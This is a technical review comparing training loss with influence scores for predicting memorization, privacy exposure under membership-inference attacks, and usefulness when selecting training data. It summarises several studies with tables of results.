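Pollock and colleagues trained networks on 25,000 images and ran LiRA with 256 reference models. They counted an image as exposed if LiRA identified it as a training image at a threshold that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 images outside the training set. The table gives the percentage of exposed images among the 250 ranked highest by each score. The third column gives the percentage expected if the images were chosen at random.

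| Dataset | Network | All images | Final loss | LT-IQR | Mean loss over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet28-2 | 10% | 21% | 92% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet28-2 | 24% | 27% | 97% | 96% |
| CINIC-10 | WideResNet28-2 | 13% | 30% | 94% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 5% | 21% | 79% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet40-4 | 9% | 11% | 91% | not reported |

Final loss was hardly better than a random choice on CIFAR-100 and with the largest network on CIFAR-10. Gradient norms did no better than final loss. An earlier study by Leemann, Prenkaj and Kasneci found that final loss was the best of several predictors of attack success. But Pollock and colleagues point out that the study looked at correlations over the whole dataset, not at the few most exposed examples.

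Mean loss, and therefore cumulative sample loss, works about as well as LT-IQR. Some other summaries of the loss do much worse. The difference between the loss at one early epoch and the final loss reached 51% to 78%, and the highest loss in any epoch reached only 13% to 42%. These two summaries are probably too noisy because they rely on only one or two epochs.

To see why final loss fails, Pollock and colleagues formed two groups of 100 CIFAR-10 images whose loss was still high at epoch 11. The network eventually fitted one group almost perfectly, and 29% of those images were exposed. In the other group, whose loss stayed fairly high, 12% were exposed, compared with about 5% of average images.

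An image that the network fits late but fully has almost no loss in models trained on it and a high loss in models that never saw it. An image that stays hard to fit has a high loss in both. If the late-fitted image has an average loss of 0.05 in models trained with it and 4 in models trained without it, and the hard image has average losses of 3 and 5, then deleting the late-fitted image has about twice the effect. But its final loss is 60 times smaller, so final loss ranks the two images in the wrong order.

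Mean loss is high for both kinds of image. It probably worked here because every network fitted more than 99% of its training images, so few stayed hard. LT-IQR might do better than mean loss on a dataset with many ambiguous or unlearnable examples. But LT-IQR can be close to zero for an image that the network fits only in the last quarter of training, because both quartiles can be high.

Recording losses during training barely changed the time per epoch, which was 21.1 seconds with recording and 20.9 without. In the main experiments, Pollock and colleagues instead measured losses in a separate pass over the undistorted images, because training randomly cropped and flipped them. This raised the time to 24.8 seconds per epoch, about 20% more. When they counted an image as exposed if any of three attacks identified it, RMIA with two reference models reached 96% and LT-IQR reached 93%.

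The 92% for LT-IQR and the recalls for last-layer influence don't show which score is better. Pollock and colleagues did not test influence, and they measured exposure in the same network that produced the losses, so the score and the target share some noise from that training run. Dorseuil and colleagues averaged exposure over many other models and did not test losses from earlier epochs.

According to both studies, acting on a ranking can make it out of date. Earlier research found that deleting the most exposed examples makes some of the remaining ones more exposed, although Pollock and colleagues note that the overall risk still falls. A team that deletes its 500 highest-ranked photographs would need to retrain the model and recompute the scores.

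### Near-duplicates

Even a perfect ranking by self-influence can miss examples that a model has memorized. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 records in five versions each, the original and four near-duplicates with one token of the answer replaced. The researchers measured how much including one record in training lowered the loss on another.

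BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the model's answer matches the true one. The influence margin is the largest influence on a record divided by the second largest.

| Records | Self-influence | BLEU | Influence margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.41 | 0.07 | 9.1 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates have about a third of the self-influence of records without them, but the model reproduces their answers about five times as closely. Each of these records is one of five versions, and when a model trains without one version, each of the other four still has a 50% chance of being in its data. About 94% of the models trained without a given version therefore trained on at least one near-copy, so deleting that version changes little.

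Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10, where near-duplicates occur naturally. They trained 1,000 networks and looked for images with above-median self-influence and a low influence margin. For the image with the lowest margin, self-influence was 0.6680, while the influence of a nearly identical image was 0.6681.

Loss would probably have the same problem, because near-copies also lower each other's loss. Loss and self-influence could then agree closely while both rank an extractable text near the bottom. The low score correctly indicates that deleting one copy would have little effect, but it is misleading about whether the model can reproduce the text, since preventing that requires deleting all the near-copies. Finding them requires cross-influence or a direct search for similar texts.

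### Predicting memorization in language models

*Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* presents a method that pauses training early to predict what the finished model will memorize. The method can also use loss as its score. The experiments used three models with about 7 billion parameters each, three sets of multiple-choice or ethical questions, and 100 reference models for LiRA. A text counted as memorized if, under LiRA, it was at least 55 times more likely to be in the training data than not.

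For Gemma, one of the models, the loss when training paused had an AUROC of 77.2% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 77.6% for the paper's preferred score, which is based on each text's internal representation. The two were also very close on average over five combinations of model and dataset, so the more elaborate score hardly improved the ranking. The advantage of the preferred score is that it has a ready-made cut-off at zero, whereas a team using loss has to choose a threshold.

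Loss may have done so well because of when it was measured. The models trained for a single epoch, and training paused 20% to 40% of the way through. The model had not yet seen most of the texts at that point, so its loss on them was a held-out loss. Pausing to score every text took the compute of about two thirds of an epoch, while the reference models took the compute of 100 epochs.

An AUROC of 77% still leaves many false alarms when memorization is rare. With the cut-off at zero, the preferred score flagged 66% of memorized texts and 23% of the others, on average. For Llama 2 on general-knowledge questions, 2.8% of texts were memorized, so at those average rates only about one in 13 flagged texts would be memorized. The AUROC was higher when only the most strongly memorized texts counted as memorized, and also for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, where the prediction came after 4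 of 300 epochs.

Evidence from pretraining is less favourable to loss. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The paper used a form of influence that splits the change in a model's loss into contributions from individual training steps, parameters and data. Features from this decomposition were better than loss at predicting which sequences were memorized, particularly in larger models and early in training.

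Much of Pythia's memorization occurred very early, before the models had learned basic general patterns. This conflicts with the usual reason for expecting early loss to predict memorization, which is that a model first learns what examples have in common and memorizes the exceptions later. However, the study counts a training sequence as memorized if the model reproduces it word for word, so a sequence can qualify because it occurs many times. Deleting one copy of such a sequence may have little effect, as with the near-duplicates.

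### Evidence across many datasets

No published study appears to have correlated loss directly with influence scores across many datasets. Dorseuil and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the two, testing eight pairs, but they measured both against attack success instead of against each other.

The nearest alternative is *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022), which covers 22 tabular datasets and four popular software packages. It compares eight influence methods with one another and with a random ranking by removing or relabelling the highest-ranked training examples and retraining. The main comparison omits loss and ranks training examples by their effect on test predictions (cross-influence).

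Its formulas do show what loss would leave out. A boosted model adds up many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the examples into groups called leaves and changes the prediction by the same amount for every example in a leaf. BoostIn, an adaptation of TracIn, adds up an example's influence tree by tree. With squared error, an example's influence on itself in one tree is proportional to

$$\frac{(r-\theta)(r-\eta\theta)}{m+\lambda}$$

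where r is the example's residual before the tree, θ is the leaf's correction, η is the learning rate, m is the number of training examples in the leaf and λ is a penalty. The numerator behaves much like a loss. The denominator has the role of leverage, as the number of houses in a district does in the house-price model. A sum of losses over all the trees would therefore rank examples much as BoostIn's self-influence does if leaves were similar in size, but it would rank examples that often fall in small leaves too low.

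## Can loss tell which examples help a particular prediction or skill?

Cross-influence measures how much a training example helps with a particular target, such as labeling one photograph correctly or getting better at arithmetic. An example's loss is the same whatever the target, so it can't replace cross-influence in general. It could still help a team choose training data if high-loss or low-loss examples tend to be useful for many targets.

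### Equal loss, opposite effects

Take a linear regression with two inputs and two parameters, in which XᵀX is 10 times the identity matrix. Training example A has the input (1, 1) and B has (1, −1). The model's prediction is too low by 1 on both, so both have a loss of 1. Both also have a leverage of 0.2, so they have the same self-influence.

The table shows how the loss on three queries changes when we delete A or B and refit the model. The original prediction for each query is 0.5 too low.

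| Query input | Loss with all the data | Loss without A | Loss without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| (0, −1) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Deleting A lowers both parameters by 0.125. Deleting B lowers the first parameter by 0.125 and raises the second by the same amount. So A helps with the first query and hurts the second, B does the opposite, and both help with the third. Any single ranking of A and B is wrong for one of the first two queries.

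With many queries, the limit depends on how much their influence rankings have in common. If m rankings have an average Spearman correlation of r with one another, the average correlation between any single ranking and all of them is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,r}{m}}$$

For a large number of queries, the highest average correlation a single list can have with their influence rankings is about √r, where r is the average correlation between the rankings for different queries. If r is 0.04, the limit is about 0.2. Only the best possible list reaches this limit, and there is no reason to expect loss to produce it.

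Loss may be a better guide to the size of an example's effect than to its sign. With a damped Hessian, the influence of z on z′ can't exceed the square root of the product of their self-influences, so an example with very little self-influence can't have much effect on any query. Within that limit, the effect depends on how well the two gradients align. Suppose the alignments are normally distributed around zero, and the log of the square root of self-influence has a standard deviation of 1. That log then has a correlation of 0.67 with the log of the effect's size, but self-influence has no correlation with the effect itself, because helpful and harmful effects cancel. So even if loss were a perfect substitute for self-influence, it could only rule out examples that have little effect.

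### When the important words have a low loss

In text, loss can also be a poor guide to size, because the low-loss penalty applies to each token separately. Once a language model has learned a fact, its loss on the tokens that state the fact is close to zero. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token:

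$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the usual one is only 1 − p times as large. A document's gradient therefore comes mostly from tokens that the model predicts badly, and those tokens may have nothing to do with the fact.

To test this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it, so Yu and colleagues knew which documents each search should find. One test used 50 facts, 50 documents for each, and an equal number of irrelevant documents written in the same format as the queries. The table shows the share of a fact's 50 documents that appeared in the top 50 when the researchers ranked documents by the dot product of gradients.

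| Gradient | Average over all tokens | Average over the 10 highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 1% | 30% |
| Negative log-odds | 35% | 100% |

Across six attribution methods and all the invented datasets, the two changes together raised this share by 35 to 72 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds gradient on an existing fact-tracing benchmark by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's usual ranking and by 40% with log-odds gradients, so the log-odds ranking found documents that mattered much more.

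Yu and colleagues did not test a ranking by loss. It would probably have the same fault as the usual gradient, which is that it favours documents full of unpredictable tokens. Reversing the ranking wouldn't help, because it would favour every document the model predicts well, whichever fact the document states.

### Perplexity against influence for choosing training data

Tracing one fact with loss is hard, but choosing thousands of texts to improve a general skill might be easier because many texts could be useful. For this task, researchers usually express loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which ranks texts in the same order. The model has not yet trained on the candidate texts, so there are no logged losses to reuse, and computing perplexity takes a forward pass on each text.

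*ZOIF* compares perplexity and influence directly. Each method chose 10,000 fine-tuning examples from a pool of 200,000 instructions with answers. The target tasks were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning problems) and SQuAD (questions about a passage of text). The influence methods used 3,354 examples of these tasks to decide which training examples would help.

ZOIF's own method first estimates the average gradient on the target examples by randomly shifting the parameters 30 times and measuring the loss after each shift. It then applies an approximate inverse Hessian to get a direction that raises the loss on the target tasks. Like Forward-INF, it measures how much each candidate's loss changes after a small step in that direction. If the candidate's loss also rises, training on it should help with the target tasks. The difference between the candidate's two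 losses therefore contains information about the target that a single loss lacks.

The table gives the average score on the three tasks after fine-tuning. The ZOIF score is averaged over four versions that treat the Hessian differently, because picking the best version after seeing the results would overstate how well the method works. LESS and TRAK needed too much memory for two of the models.

| Selection method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-2-7B |
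|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.7 | 41.9 | 61.1 | 47.0 |
| Highest perplexity | 50.4 | 39.1 | 60.7 | 44.7 |
| Middle perplexity | 50.7 | 39.5 | 60.4 | 44.0 |
| Embedding similarity | 50.0 | 41.5 | 61.3 | 47.9 |
| ZOIF, average of four versions | 51.4 | 43.1 | 60.4 | 47.9 |
| LESS | 51.7 | 44.5 | – | – |
| TRAK | 50.6 | 45.7 | – | – |

On both Llama models, choosing examples by perplexity scored 2 to 3 points lower than choosing at random. Influence did better than perplexity on those models, but on Qwen3-1.7B random selection was about as good as any other method. Most of the advantage of influence came from SQuAD, where LESS and TRAK scored about 72 with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 62 for random selection and 57 for the highest-perplexity examples. On MMLU with Qwen3-0.6B, the highest-perplexity examples did better than LESS, 45.8 to 43.2, but both scores were below the model's 47.1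 before fine-tuning.

*ZOIF* repeats the experiment with a separate selection for each task. A perplexity ranking doesn't depend on the task, so the selected examples should be the same as before. But the average for selecting the highest-perplexity examples on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 39.1 to 40.3, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. Embedding similarity, which can take the task into account, improved from 41.5 to 44.9.

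The settings of an influence method can matter as much as the choice of method. For example, a larger step size raised the SQuAD score of one version of ZOIF from 59 to 69. ZOIF's rankings also had little overlap with the gradient-based reference but led to similar results after fine-tuning, so similar final scores are weak evidence that two rankings agree.

### Counting the compute spent on scoring

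A selection method has to be good enough to justify the compute it uses. If the scoring model is as large as the model to be fine-tuned, scoring the whole pool by perplexity takes about as much compute as training on a third of it. A team that scores this way and then trains on the best 5% could use the same compute to train on a random 38% of the pool. Scoring by gradients takes enough compute to train on the entire pool.

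Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, made this comparison with over 600 fine-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared random selection with four methods:

- BM25, a search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the target examples and gives rare words more weight;
- similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model produces to represent each text's meaning;
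- perplexity;
- LESS.

BM25 took almost no compute. Perplexity took about 35 times as much as embeddings, and LESS took about five times as much as perplexity.

When the trained model had 7 or 13 billion parameters, BM25 and embeddings generally gave the best results for a given amount of total compute. When it had 70 billion, perplexity and LESS did better once the team trained on more than 5% of the data. Scoring still used a 7-billion-parameter model, so it took only a small part of the total compute. Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity is worth the compute when the trained model is about five times as large as the scoring model, and gradient-based scoring when it is about ten times as large.

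When Yin and Rush counted only the compute for training, LESS was consistently best and perplexity came closest to it. Perplexity lost to similarity search because it needed more compute, not because it chose worse examples. Perplexity did poorly in *ZOIF*, which computed it with the original model. Yin and Rush first fine-tuned the scoring model on examples of the target task, so their perplexity scores depended on the target. This information about the target may explain their better result, though the models and data also differed.

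Another advantage of gradient scores is that a team can compute the candidates' gradients once and reuse them for other tasks. Even with that reuse, LESS with a 7-billion-parameter scoring model needed 20 target tasks before it beat the best alternatives at the same compute.

### Which end of the loss ranking to keep

A team that selects by loss must also decide whether to keep examples with high, low or middling loss. Yin and Rush used middle perplexity for MMLU and the highest perplexity for BBH. Loss alone can't settle the question, because it combines two quantities. If texts come from some true distribution, the model's expected loss is

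$$\text{expected loss}=\text{entropy of the text}+\text{KL divergence of the model from the true distribution}$$

The entropy is the part of the loss that comes from what nobody could predict. A string of random digits has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, per digit, and training on other random strings can't lower the average loss on a new one below that. Training can reduce the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The model could therefore learn from a clear explanation of an unfamiliar subject, even if its average loss were also 2.3.

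The learnable part isn't always worth learning either. A badly scanned page may contain regular errors, and a model that learns them becomes better at predicting bad scans. Low loss is just as ambiguous, because the text may be an excellent example of something the model already knows or a phrase that appears on thousands of web pages. Similarly, in the experiments on pruning image datasets, keeping only the hardest images often did worse than random selection.

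In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that solutions with a middling loss taught mathematics best. They had eleven teacher models write solutions to the same 5,000 problems, then trained five student models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on each teacher's solutions. The table shows some results for one student, Qwen-2.5-7B. The loss is the student's average loss per token on the solutions before training.

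| Teacher | Student's loss | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7% |

For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the eleven sets of solutions by several scores and compared the rankings with the student's accuracy. The average Spearman correlation had an absolute value of 0.49 for loss and 0.11 for influence computed with EK-FAC. The influence average is low partly because the correlations were positive for some students and negative for others, with absolute values from 0.19 to 0.59. With eleven sets, chance alone gives a correlation above about 0.6 in absolute value in 5% of cases. The comparison also uses averages over whole sets, so it doesn't show which score ranks single solutions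 better.

A score computed without the student did better than both, at 0.65. It combined a solution's length with the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

The best score in the study was the rank-surprisal ratio, with a correlation of 0.86. It is the sum of the tokens' ranks divided by the sum of their losses, and a lower value is better. A token's rank is 1 if the student gave it the highest probability, 2 if it had the second highest, and so on up to a limit of 100. A token with a probability of 0.1 that ranks second adds 2 to the sum of ranks and 2.3 to the sum of losses. A token with a probability of 0.001 that ranks 80th adds 80 and 6.9. Both have a high loss, but the first was one of the student's top alternatives, while the second was far down its ranking. The ratio separates these two kinds of high loss, which perplexity does not distinguish.

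Yang and colleagues also used the scores to choose one of 33 solutions to each problem. Averaged over the five students, accuracy was 44.0% for random choices, 45.1% for the solutions with the lowest loss, 47.7% for those with the smallest gradients and 51.3% for those with the lowest ratio. They did not test influence this way. Like loss, the ratio needs only one forward pass. It took 1 GPU-hour for 5,000 solutions, compared with 32 for influence. So a forward pass can give a much better score than the loss, at least for worked solutions in mathematics.

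### Similarity search and small distilled models

If the aim is to save compute, similarity search has a clear advantage over loss because it takes the target into account. Like loss, the embeddings of the training texts don't depend on the target, so a team can compute them once and search them for any number of targets. A team could also compute influence for a small share of the texts and train a small model to predict it for the rest.

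In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared both options with gradients. They took a 1-billion-parameter language model at two points in its pretraining and trained it for 200 more steps on the texts each method chose. The target for selection was LAMBADA, a collection of passages, and the table gives the average score on seven other tasks. The last column compares each method's total compute with that of random selection.

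| Selection method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 49.8 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 1 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 47.5 | 50.2 | 4.3 |
| Similarity of gradients | 47.6 | 50.3 | 11 |
| MATES, a small model that predicts influence | 47.8 | 50.1 | 1.13 |
| Classifier of educational value | 47.7 | 50.6 | 1.07 |

The gradient method used about ten times as much compute as BM25 or MATES for nearly the same result. All the differences were small, and all the methods were sensitive to how much randomness Jiao and colleagues added to vary the selection. They did not include perplexity in the comparison.

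The classifier did well even though, like loss, it gives each text one score regardless of the target. This suggests that a fixed ranking can work when the aim is broad ability, as long as the score measures something that helps with most tasks. Loss measures how unpredictable a text is, which is much less closely related to usefulness.

For fine-tuning on a single task, representation similarity again did at least as well as gradients. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a weighted form of similarity scored 62.4 on MMLU, the gradient-based method LESS scored 60.0, and three random selections scored between 59.4 and 60.9.

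Similarity doesn't measure whether a text helps or harms. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and asked each method to find them. On the 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for LESS. When they added safe refusals of similar requests to the harmless set, representation similarity fell to 0.59 and LESS to 0.37. A refusal resembles an unsafe answer to the same request but should have the opposite effect on the model. Influence scores should in theory tell the two apart by sign, but LESS, which estimates influence, confused them too.

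Shared words can also make similarity search look better than it is. BM25 did well on the invented facts in Yu and colleagues' experiment because the unusual function names appeared in both the queries and the right documents. Jiao and colleagues removed these clues by replacing names in the training texts, for example "Microsoft" with "Google". On a 1-billion-parameter model, BM25 then placed 31% of the relevant texts in its top 50, while representation similarity placed 38% and LESS placed 50%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity and the best gradient method both reached 63%. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also reports that its method did better than BM25 and embedding search. Like ZOIF, the method alters the model to raise or lower the loss on a generated sentence and measures how the losses on the training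 texts change.

Finding the texts that state a fact differs somewhat from finding the texts that taught it to a model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) studied an 8-billion-parameter model and found that BM25 was better than the influence method TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact, but it notes that other kinds of text can also influence the model's answer. Sindlinger and colleagues examined this by training GPT-2-type models with and without the texts that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. The texts with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. A similarity search could miss such indirect evidence.

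Influence scores are not a reliable standard for language models either. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed relatively poorly on several tasks, and suggested that earlier successes depended on the cases chosen. Even when each text's score is accurate, the top-scoring texts may not make a good training set together. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), taking the texts with the highest gradient scores gave the worst accuracy of the methods compared, probably because those texts were too similar. Selecting by loss or similarity can cause the same problem.
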